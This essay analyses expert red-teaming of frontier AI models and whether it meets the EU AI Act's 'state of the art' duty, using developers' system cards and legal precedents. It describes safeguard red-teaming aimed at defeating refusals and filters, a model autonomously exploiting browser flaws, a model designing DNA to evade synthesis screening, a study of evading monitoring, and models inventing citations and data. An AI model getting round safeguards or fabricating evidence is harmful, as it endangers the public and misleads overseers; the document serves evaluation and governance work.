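# Expert red-teaming of frontier AI models: is it state of the art without a common protocol, and what could the law require?

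## What expert red-teaming is and how an exercise runs

Expert red-teaming is the structured probing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by people with professional knowledge of a hazard, such as virology or software exploitation. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, organise it mainly before release to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers, and whether its safeguards would prevent such use. The findings inform release decisions, and developers publish some of them in the system card, a document that accompanies the model and describes its testing and safeguards. Where a law requires developers to evaluate their models at the "state of the art", a regulator has to decide whether this practice meets that standard. This is difficult because the field has no common protocol, meaning a written procedure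 that sets who tests, what access, instructions and time they get, how experts rate the results, and what the developer reports.

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers imitate an attacker and try to get into a particular network or site. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounted this history after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and called the term's meaning in AI "fuzzier". A security team can judge the result by whether it got in, but testers of a language model first have to decide what counts as a failure. The workshop's participants, who came from universities, government and companies, acknowledged that no best practices existed for this work.

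The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gave an early and broad definition in its October 2023 paper *What is Red Teaming?*. It defined the practice as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The paper's case studies range from biosecurity specialists questioning an Anthropic model to a Google DeepMind project in which one language model wrote test questions for another. In its contribution, Anthropic called red-teaming "presently more art than science" and said it aimed to standardise the practice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of external testers to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

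### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In capability red-teaming, experts probe what a model could do for an attacker, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. In safeguard red-teaming, experts try to defeat the protections around a deployed model, such as its trained refusals and the filters that screen questions and answers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes such adversarial testing as structured attempts to get around safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour. Microsoft did both when it built Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its specialists first explored the model without any Microsoft protections to identify the risks. A larger group later tested the chatbot with protections in place and still found new risks.

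Capability tests and safeguard tests measure different things, and a result from one is weak evidence about the other. If experts get no dangerous help from a protected model, the model may lack the knowledge or may have refused. Refusals lowered the red-teaming results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card appeared in September 2026, so the company relied on a "helpful-only" version, one without the safeguards that make a model decline harmful requests. A panel that finds a helpful-only model alarming still does not know how long the public version's filters would hold. CSET suggested that tests of safeguards should always include an unguarded version of the same model, so that testers can compare the two.

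The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes red-teaming from capability evaluation by how much the testers act as adversaries, but developers routinely use the word for expert tests of capability too. Readers therefore cannot tell what was tested from a bare statement that experts "red-teamed" a model. Nor does such a statement assure them that the model is safe, because, as CSET pointed out, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

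System cards report other methods alongside expert red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. The Frontier Model Forum describes red-team exercises, by contrast, as dynamic and interactive, so that an expert can follow up a revealing answer. In an automated attack, software, often another AI model, writes the hostile prompts in place of a human specialist. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, often novices, by comparing those with access to it with those without. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised uplift trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges.

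### From threat model to published report

Two capability tests illustrate the steps of an exercise. One is Anthropic's chemical and biological red-teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the other, in which the company's security experts directed the model to attack a web browser and an operating system.

An exercise begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker, the attacker's goal and the route to harm that the test should represent. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and tools, write out a scenario and look for the bottlenecks where a model's help would matter most. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic works with two kinds of attacker. The less skilled has basic technical training, such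 as an undergraduate science degree, and wants a weapon of a known type. The more capable is a well-resourced team that wants a novel weapon and, without a model's help, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. OpenAI's test concerned a model acting alone. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention.

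The developer still chooses which kind of attacker to consider. According to the Forum, company thresholds for cyber risk mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled, well-funded groups. Several of these thresholds depend on whether a model gives "significant" help, a term that the Forum concedes has no agreed meaning. Two companies could therefore test for the same hazard with equal care but answer different questions.

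The threat model narrows the choice of testers but doesn't determine whom to recruit. Anthropic assembled specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity and, for the first time, also used its in-house STEM Fellows. OpenAI relied on internal experts for the browser and operating-system tests and had Irregular, an outside security laboratory, run separate evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues value outsiders mainly for their knowledge and their independence, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. They add that internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test, and that outsiders may have interests of their own, because early access to a model can benefit their research or business. As models' answers become more sophisticated, testers also need to know more to judge how dangerous those answers are. A protocol would have to define expertise,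 set a number of experts and specify who selects them.

The next decision is which version of the model testers get, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off. An early version without protections may reveal emerging abilities, but it tends to be harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A version close to release gives a more accurate picture of the protections. A test after release gives the most accurate picture, but by then users already have the model. Anthropic's experts generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot that the company considered representative. It still refused a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic thinks some of the snapshot's scientific weaknesses may be more pronounced than in other versions. So even when a company tries to remove the safeguards, testers may not see the model's full ability.

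Access also includes tools. OpenAI gave Astra the targets' source code, common tools for vulnerability research, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional AI workers that the main model can direct). Elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, can affect the headline result. Irregular tested the same model in sealed environments without public internet access and observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reported a working attack on the official release of a hardened browser. The tasks and targets also differed, so internet access alone cannot explain the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to match elicitation to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. That principle is sensible, but it does not specify how much elicitation is enough.

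Written instructions turn the threat model into tasks. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's instructions may describe the model and its safeguards, name the priority risks and explain how to record findings. Exploratory exercises let testers choose what to test, while structured ones fix the domains and threat models in advance. Exercises also differ in how much the expert may help the model. In OpenAI's cyber exercise, experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research, even though human researchers normally do both when they work with such systems. In Anthropic's biological exercise, experts guided the model as they developed scenarios with it. The biological exercise therefore measured an expert and a model together, while the cyber exercise measured the model. Each design suits its threat model, but the results are not directly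 comparable.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 manual exercises and automated methods and identified thirteen dimensions on which instructions vary, including the expertise required, the definition of harm, the rules of conduct and the incentives. It found that the instructions for two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost nothing in common.

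What the probing finds depends on the person doing it. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 tended to offer optimistic plans, play down practical obstacles and revise readily when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. So a strong panel may get better plans out of a model than its likely misusers would, and a weak one may miss what a skilled attacker could extract.

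The time allowed also affects what an exercise can find. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then determined that the build it had attacked lacked some of the security protections of the version in ordinary use. They asked the model to adapt its method to the official release, and it succeeded after a further 12 hours. If the exercise had stopped at 30 hours, the team would have known only that the weaker build could be broken. Feffer and colleagues found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises they reviewed.

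Anthropic used two rating scales. The first measures uplift, the help a model adds beyond what a person could find elsewhere, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The second measures the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3, where 3 means a credible route that a motivated expert could follow without significant changes. The biologists scored scenarios they had produced with the model themselves. Their median uplift score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In a separate Anthropic exercise on crop disease, independent experts did the grading, so a developer can keep the graders separate from the people who work with the model.

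Even when the outcome of a test is clear, such as whether the model gains control of a browser, the meaning of a success depends on how well defended the target was. The Forum notes that the industry has little consensus on what counts as good security practice. It suggests that developers may need to agree on what "state of the art" security is, a phrase that also causes problems in the legal duty to test.

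Adjudication means turning individual ratings into a finding, and Anthropic's chemistry panel shows why it needs a rule. Two experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, which is close to the wording of level 3. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. If the scores were 3, 3 and 0, the median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of statistic changes the panel's result by a full level. The low score might reflect a poor judgement, a different specialism or a real failure that the other experts did not encounter. Anthropic reported the disagreement and judged the overall findings comparable to those for the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, but its account of the panel contains no rule for reconciling the ratings.

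The second judgement is whether the ratings show that the model has reached the risk threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists in its more demanding threat model, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The Forum considers inferring real-world risk from test performance one of the hardest parts of such assessments, and recommends some separation between the teams that develop a model and those that assess it. Ahmad and colleagues go further in one respect, writing that red-teaming needs thresholds specified from outside, as well as accountability for the risks it uncovers.

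Last, the developer decides what to report. Anthropic published its scales and a chart of individual ratings. OpenAI gave the times and outcomes of its tests but withheld product names, detailed configurations and how the exploits worked, because some systems might not be fixed yet. That is a good reason, but it leaves outside readers unable to check how hard the targets were. Ahmad and colleagues list items a developer might disclose, including the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and examples that influenced decisions, but leave the selection to the developer. Feffer and colleagues are stricter and consider results uninterpretable without the instructions that produced them. A common protocol would have to separate what the public needs to see from what only a regulator or a trusted reviewer should receive.

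A practice can be widespread, technically advanced and unstandardised at once. By 2023, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were using specialists to probe frontier models. Three years later, OpenAI's experts oversaw a test in which a model discovered and exploited previously unknown browser flaws, and developers were still making most of the choices above for themselves. A law may treat these properties separately. It can require what most practitioners accept and use, the most advanced methods shown to work, or the newest scientific knowledge. Whether any of these requirements presupposes a shared written procedure is a separate question.

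## What "state of the art" means in law and whether it needs a common protocol

### Three levels of technical maturity

German lawyers sort technical standards on a three-step scale that comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to revoke it. The Atomic Energy Act allowed such a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1*, decided on 8 August 1978, that court upheld the statute and described three ways in which a law can tie a duty to technical progress.

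When a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, an official or judge only has to find out what most working practitioners think, but the standard lags behind new technology. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which, according to the court, "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation". A method may therefore qualify while most of the profession still does something else, so officials have to judge the method itself, not just count how many people use it. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to existing scientific knowledge, which means the operator must provide the best possible protection against dangers and risks, even where ordinary practice has not caught up with the science.

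Proof that a method works became part of the middle level later, through ordinances on hazardous substances and industrial safety, according to *Standardization and the state of the art* by KAN, the German commission that deals with workplace safety in technical standards. The ordinances define the state of the art as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods, and call for particular attention to comparable ones that have succeeded in practice. A new way of running a red-teaming panel of virologists could qualify under the court's wording before anyone had a record of its results, but under the ordinances' wording a developer would need to point to some record, if only that of a comparable method. At the highest level, a developer would have to act on the newest findings about how testers' instructions change results, even if no competitor had yet done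 so.

The farmer's case also concerned vagueness. The court accepted that when a law leaves a term undefined, administrators and, in litigation, judges have the hard task of working out what it requires. It still preferred that to rigid rules, which it thought would hold back both technical development and the protection of the public. A legislature can therefore demand the state of the art without writing the test procedure itself, as long as someone competent decides what the term requires. The judgment concerns the German constitution and does not control how courts read EU law, but its three levels help to sort the competing definitions in EU texts.

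### How EU texts define the phrase

The duty that matters most to frontier developers is in *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. Since 2 August 2025, paragraph 1(a) has required these providers to evaluate their models in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the EU's code of practice for these models specifies how to determine which measures count as state of the art.

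Article 8 of the Act, on high-risk AI systems, refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (quoted in *Governance-as-Code*, 2026), but Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". A lawyer could infer that legislators wanted a test for the most capable models that does not depend on wide acceptance. The chapter on general-purpose models, which EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, supports that inference a little. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example as algorithms and hardware improve. Here the phrase means the current state of the technology, regardless of who has accepted it. Neither comparison is conclusive, since drafters do not always choose their words so carefully.

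The Commission's request to the European standards bodies supports the opposite view. As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes it, the state of the art is a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include research still at an experimental stage. This definition mixes the lowest and middle Kalkar levels, because it restores the acceptance requirement that the German court had dropped. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) called the meaning vague "to the point of being circular", because it is unclear whether standards have to match an existing state of technical capability or determine it themselves. The Commission drafted the wording while the Act was still a proposal, which is a reason not to let it control how the final text of Article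 55 is read.

KAN describes another EU approach, from the Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive. Under the guide, a technical solution is state of the art if it uses the most effective means, at a reasonable cost given the seriousness of the harm, and is generally available on the market. Manufacturers need not adopt solutions still under development. A machine-tool maker can apply this test by consulting suppliers' catalogues, but a model developer has no equivalent source for finding the most effective way to organise a panel of weapons specialists.

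The safety and security chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best for assessing and reducing those risks at a given time. The glossary also recognises "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter.

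| Term and source | Does the method need acceptance? | What must the method have shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted good practice, German case law | Yes, by most practitioners | Success in the field |
| State of the art, Kalkar judgment | No | No practical confirmation needed |
| State of the art, later German ordinances | Not stated | Advanced development, with particular weight on comparable methods that have worked in the field |
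| State of the art, Commission's request for AI standards | Yes, as good practice | Support from consolidated science, technology and experience |
| State of the art, Machinery Directive guide | No, but it must be generally available on the market | Greatest effectiveness at reasonable cost |
| State of the art, Code of Practice | No, it goes beyond what providers accept | A place at the forefront, with no test for this |

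Under the Code, universal use cannot prove that a method is state of the art. If every signatory convened a panel of virologists before each release, that would be good evidence that providers accept such panels, and so that panels are best practice. To show that panels are state of the art, a provider would need different evidence, for instance that expert panels find dangers other tests miss.

Universal use should not disqualify a method as state of the art either. If "goes beyond best practice" were read literally, a method would lose that status once every competitor had copied it, even if it worked as well as before. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so it makes more sense to compare the method with known alternatives than to count the companies that use it.

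The distinction matters because the Code sets the higher level for this task. Signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and the Code gives red-teaming as an example of an evaluation method. They also recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So a signatory that shows only that its red-teaming matches its competitors' has not shown that it meets the commitment. A provider that has not signed the Code is not bound by this definition and could argue for the looser one in the Commission's request for standards.

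### Does Article 55 require a shared protocol?

Article 55(1)(a) requires an evaluation to follow standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. An improvised exercise would therefore fall short however skilled it was, as would a standardised procedure built on outdated attacks. The Article introduces adversarial testing with the word "including", which on its most natural reading makes the testing part of the evaluation and so subject to both requirements.

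A provider could dispute that last step. *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, describes the same duty as performing the necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and does not mention standardised protocols. But a recital explains an article and cannot remove words from it. The provider has a stronger argument about experts, because neither text mentions them. Software that generates hostile prompts also performs adversarial testing, so a provider has a duty to recruit virologists or exploit developers only if testing without them would fall short of the state of the art.

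"Standardised" could mean that providers must use a shared protocol. In ordinary speech, a procedure that only one company follows is not standardised, even if the company has documented it carefully. The article separately requires providers to document their adversarial testing, so "standardised" would add little if a private document were enough. A shared protocol would also let the regulator compare two companies' results without first accounting for differences in testers, model versions and scoring.

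The main difficulty with reading Article 55 to require a shared protocol is that none existed when the duty began. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues reported in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (November 2024) that there were no standards to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models. CSET's workshop participants were saying much the same about red-teaming a month later. If Article 55 required a shared protocol, every provider would have been in breach on the first day, however well it tested. Defenders of this reading can fairly criticise the companies for not using their year's notice to write one through the Frontier Model Forum, but that is weak evidence that legislators meant to impose a duty nobody could yet perform.

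On the other reading, each provider may standardise its own procedure. The structure of the article favours this. Where legislators wanted a formal common standard, they wrote "harmonised standard", which means a European standard that the Commission has requested. Paragraph 2 lets providers rely on a code of practice until such a standard appears, and compliance with the standard then earns a presumption of conformity. Even once a standard exists, a provider that follows neither it nor the code can still demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Code likewise sets requirements for the quality of evaluations, and for the staff, time and access behind them, but does not prescribe a single red-teaming procedure.

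This second reading is the better one for now, but it gives providers less freedom than it may seem to. For a private protocol to count as standardised, the company has to write it before the test, apply it to successive models and versions, and record any departures from it. A company that changes its testers, instructions and rating rules for each release has no standard, even if it documents them. The word "standardised" also matters where a tested common tool exists, because a provider that ignores it ought to explain why its own is at least as good. Others may reasonably disagree with this reading. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

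A common protocol also would not prove that its users had reached the state of the art. KAN reports that German courts treat industrial standards as useful evidence of accepted good practice, but that a standard may reflect that practice or lag behind it. A red-teaming protocol that every company adopted in 2026 could be out of date a year later if new models learned to use tools that its writers had not considered. Agreeing on a protocol makes results easier to compare, but the protocol's quality depends on what tests under it can find.

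### Availability, proportionality and verifiability

If providers' acceptance cannot settle the matter, someone else has to judge which methods are at the forefront. Eder and colleagues, in a joint memo from The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose giving this role to the wider expert community. Scholars, civil society groups, independent specialists and providers could propose better methods, supported by peer review, independent reproduction or structured expert judgement. The EU's AI Office would then assess the claims, with help from its Scientific Panel where necessary. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details, and secure channels for submitting evidence.

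This proposal has no legal force, though its three criteria draw on precedents in EU law. Red-teaming poses a particular difficulty for it, because few people are well qualified to judge a test for biological weapons, and developers already hire some of them as testers. A panel of specialists would not be very independent if it vouched for a method that its members and their colleagues sell. The AI Office would at least need to know which developers each member had worked for.

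The first criterion, availability, requires that providers can technically adopt a measure and that it is more than an aspiration. Expert red-teaming meets this criterion as a general practice, because several developers have run such exercises since 2023. It is less clear whether the versions that look most advanced also meet it. A rival can copy Anthropic's published rating scales but not instructions that remain unpublished. A small provider may also be unable to hire the experts it needs if only a few specialists can judge a novel pathogen design.

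A method can count as available even if some of its details stay secret. The Future Society's summary allows partial disclosure where publishing a method would raise security concerns or make it less effective. For example, other companies could adopt OpenAI's procedure for the browser test without learning how the exploits worked. They would need to know what help the experts could give the model, how long the model ran and how the team confirmed a success. Companies can share much of this without giving attackers a working exploit.

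Proportionality requires the best available balance between a measure's effectiveness and the burden it imposes. Where risks are high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies stricter measures even when they impose a greater burden. When the risk is that a model could help someone with mass-casualty weapons, a few specialists' time seems a modest burden, and it would be hard to call expert red-teaming as such disproportionate. Proportionality is harder to apply when a regulator has to choose between five experts and twenty, or two days and two months. To find the best balance, the regulator would need to know how many more dangers the larger exercise finds. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, notes that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited.

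More testing can change the result, as extra hours did in OpenAI's browser test, but a regulator cannot tell from single cases how much testing is enough. A staged approach avoids part of this problem. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) cites the Code's rule that the results of lighter tests determine whether more extensive ones follow. A provider could screen every model with automated tests and bring in specialists when the scores, or the model's similarity to an earlier dangerous one, gave it reason to. But if the automated tests miss a capability that only an expert would recognise, the scores will give the provider no reason to bring one in.

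The third criterion, verifiability, is the hardest for current practice to meet. Someone other than the provider must also validate the provider's claims. The memo calls for transparent documentation of methods and, where a claim rests on empirical testing, reproducible results. The Code defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions, so that other researchers can check them. That definition suits a benchmark much better than a week of conversation between a virologist and a model. The virologist follows hunches, the model gives different answers to the same question, and the company may later retire the version tested.

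How strict the criterion is depends on what has to be repeated. Nobody can recreate the original conversations word for word, but if the exercise found a way round a safeguard, a second team can test whether the same attack works. If it produced a rating of how much help the model gives, a second panel can follow the same written procedure, and the AI Office can compare the two sets of scores. A simpler check is to give the first panel's transcripts to new graders, which tests the scoring but not the choice of questions. The Code accepts several ways to achieve reproducibility, including independent peer review and the secure release of methods and data to the AI Office, so a provider can have dangerous material checked without publishing it.

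Published accounts omit much of what others would need to repeat these exercises. Anthropic's account of its chemistry exercise gives no rule for getting from the panel's ratings to the finding, so a second panel could not repeat that step. OpenAI withheld details that an outsider would need to set up its browser test again. The AI Office may have received more information, in which case it might be able to verify an exercise that the public cannot.

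For red-teaming to be verifiable, each company needs a written protocol, because an outsider cannot repeat an exercise whose procedure no one wrote down. The protocol can differ between companies, since the outsider can repeat each company's test by following that company's protocol. The regulator needs a common protocol only if it wants to rank companies or apply one threshold to all of them.

### Common custom and adequate care

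An American negligence case shows why an industry's usual practice does not define adequate care. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have brought storm warnings in time for the masters to seek shelter. Only one company had fitted its tugs with receivers, so the owner of the two tugs could argue that it had followed the custom of the trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the tugs unseaworthy, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices.

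The case does not interpret "state of the art" and has no authority over the AI Act. It concerns what a court may find reasonable after a loss, whereas Article 55 imposes a duty before any harm occurs. Still, it suggests to developers that a panel of the usual size, working for the usual time, might be inadequate if a better method was available. Hand's reasoning depended on the fact that anyone could buy a cheap and reasonably reliable radio. Developers cannot simply buy a proven common protocol for expert red-teaming, so it would be hard to blame a company for lacking one. Some parts of such a protocol are already available and cheap. A developer can write down its instructions and decide how to combine experts' scores before testing begins, and it would have a poor excuse if it skipped these steps because its competitors do.

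### Three possible answers

A developer has a respectable case for claiming that expert red-teaming is state of the art. The Act expressly requires adversarial testing, and the Code lists red-teaming among its examples of evaluation methods. At the middle Kalkar level a method needs no general recognition, so differences between companies do not rule it out, and some variety is normal while methods are still developing. Unlike other tests, expert red-teaming lets specialists follow up on a revealing answer and notice errors that a layperson would believe. The developer can add that nobody has proposed a better way to discover an unfamiliar danger. The weakness in this case is that naming a method in the Code does not establish the quality of its use. The Code also lists question-and-answer sets and benchmarks, and no one would accept a careless benchmark as state of the art just because benchmarks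 are on the list.

A sceptic would class expert red-teaming as generally recognised practice. The leading developers use and accept it, which makes it best practice under the Code's definitions. The evidence for anything higher consists mostly of individual finds, without a measured advantage over alternatives. However, the German test for the lowest level requires solutions that practitioners have tried and tested, and what the companies share may be little more than a name. If one exercise has experts guide the model and another forbids them to offer it ideas, wide use of "expert red-teaming" is not evidence that either design is widely accepted. The sceptic might then have to conclude that the field has not yet reached even generally recognised practice.

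A regulator could also accept the method as state of the art and still find that companies do not perform it at that level. This reading fits the wording of the law best, because Article 55 applies to the protocols and tools a provider uses, and the Code commits signatories to valid and reproducible evaluations. A provider therefore cannot comply with either just by choosing the right type of test. The reading also fits what is known of practice. Different companies have already used unguarded model versions, explicit rating scales, separate graders and long test runs, so each of these is feasible and a provider that left them out would need a reason.

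This answer may describe an ideal exercise that no company has ever run. A standard that combines the best parts of several exercises could fail the memo's own test of availability, because parts that work separately may be too slow or expensive together. That is a reason to require the combination only as far as someone has shown it to be workable, but it does not excuse an exercise that has no written procedure. Signatories must also record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and show that record to the AI Office on request. A provider that could cite only its experts' credentials and its competitors' habits would have little to put in it.

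## What developers' reports say about their expert red teams

To show that expert red-teaming is best practice under the Code, a provider has to show that its peers accept it, and the usual argument is that every leading developer already does it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their 2026 models support this only in part. Both companies used specialists to test their most capable models before release, but in biology only Anthropic describes a panel that probed the model. The reports also don't show what Google, xAI, Meta, Amazon or the Chinese developers do, so a regulator needs evidence from those companies' own documents before it relies on the claim about every developer.

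### How two companies use biologists

Anthropic had specialists work through weapon scenarios with Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, and rate how much the model helped. OpenAI mentions biological red-teaming in its capability assessment of GPT-6 Astra but gives no panel size, method or result for it. The company based its finding mainly on question sets and prediction tasks.

Experts still contributed to OpenAI's tests in several ways. Virologists wrote and reviewed 322 questions about laboratory problems for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited as a human baseline averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.78%. For three newer tasks, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help it choose the score that would signal danger. It also brought 25 scientists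 and biosecurity leaders together for two days to discuss which obstacles a weapon-maker would most need a model to remove. None of this work required an expert to follow up a worrying answer or push the model towards a better plan. Both companies could truthfully tell a regulator that biologists had helped to test their models, but the regulator would learn very little from that.

SecureBio's own tests of Astra came closest to a red-team exercise. SecureBio received several pre-release versions, including a helpful-only one, and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production filters off. One test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. The helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and found possible problems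 with its efficiency and reliability that the score did not reflect, so it remained uncertain whether the design would work in practice.

OpenAI's cyber tests included work by its own experts and by the security laboratory Irregular, which published a separate account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table compares these tests with the two companies' biological and chemical tests.

| Test | Experts and qualifications | Hours | Model version and access | Rating method | Independence | What was published |
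|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, biology and chemistry panels | Number not stated; biological defence specialists and chemistry experts | Not stated | Earlier helpful-only version, generally with web search and research tools | Standard scales for uplift and feasibility; biology testers graded their own scenarios | Internal and external panels, including one from Deloitte | Summary of findings, no individual scores |
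| Mythos 5, crop-disease exercise | Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | 16 | Final version | Grades for scientific quality and feasibility | Independent graders | Order of teams and time estimates, no scores |
| Mythos 5.1, biology and chemistry panels | At least three chemists; number of biologists not stated; specialists in weapons defence, virology and biosecurity | Not stated | Earlier helpful-only version, generally with web search and research tools | Uplift from 0 to 4 and feasibility from 0 to 3, scored by the testers | External panels mentioned in one passage, only internal ones in another | Both scales and a chart of individual ratings |
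| Mythos 5.1, crop-disease exercise | Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | 16 | Not stated separately | Same graders for every team | Independent graders | Comparison of teams, no scores |
| Astra, biological red-teaming | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A mention in the capability assessment |
| Astra, SecureBio's tests | Not stated | Not stated | Pre-release, helpful-only and two safeguarded versions | Test scores and expert review | Outside non-profit | Summary in OpenAI's system card |
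| Astra, browser and operating system | Internal experts; number and qualifications not stated | Model: 29 plus 12 for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system; experts: not stated | Version not stated; source code, research tools and web access | Working exploit, checked by experts | Internal | Times and outcomes; targets and methods withheld |
| Astra, Irregular's tests | Not stated | Not stated | Version not stated; no public internet | Success against a verifiable goal | Outside laboratory working with OpenAI | Success rates by test suite and difficulty; exploit details withheld |

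Neither company states how long expert panel members spent with a model. The 16 hours are the time limit for a planning exercise, and the 29 hours are how long Astra worked on the browser. The experts may have watched throughout or checked in occasionally. Testers treat time as important. The UK AI Security Institute, which studied whether Astra could evade monitoring, warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

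### Claude Mythos 5 near its threshold

Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which is for general use and has strict safeguards, and as Mythos 5, which is for approved users. There was little dispute about the lower of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds, significant help for people with basic technical training, because the company had been unable to rule it out for weaker models. The open question was whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon.

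Its biology panels, one internal and one from the consultancy Deloitte, found that the model made expert research faster and broader. Two biology experts rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. The chemists rated its help at or near specialist level, and several testers reported that it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But they repeatedly had to make it revise or retract optimistic plans. They also found invented citations, invented data, and technical errors that would have been disastrous if missed. Deloitte's team noticed that the model often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

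The biology testers found the scenarios they had developed with the model largely feasible, but they were grading their own work, which may have made them lenient. A separate trial, graded by outside experts, gave a less alarming result. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of language models, built catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most steps, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. They also had less relevant expertise than the biology testers, so the change of graders can't explain the whole difference in results.

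Anthropic describes these teams as non-expert even though each included a biologist with a doctorate. It uses the same label for the PhD chemists in another trial, so "expert" seems to mean a specialist in the particular hazard. In that trial, each chemist worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant help compared with the internet alone, but it does not publish the scores. Because the comparison group had only three people, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result considerably.

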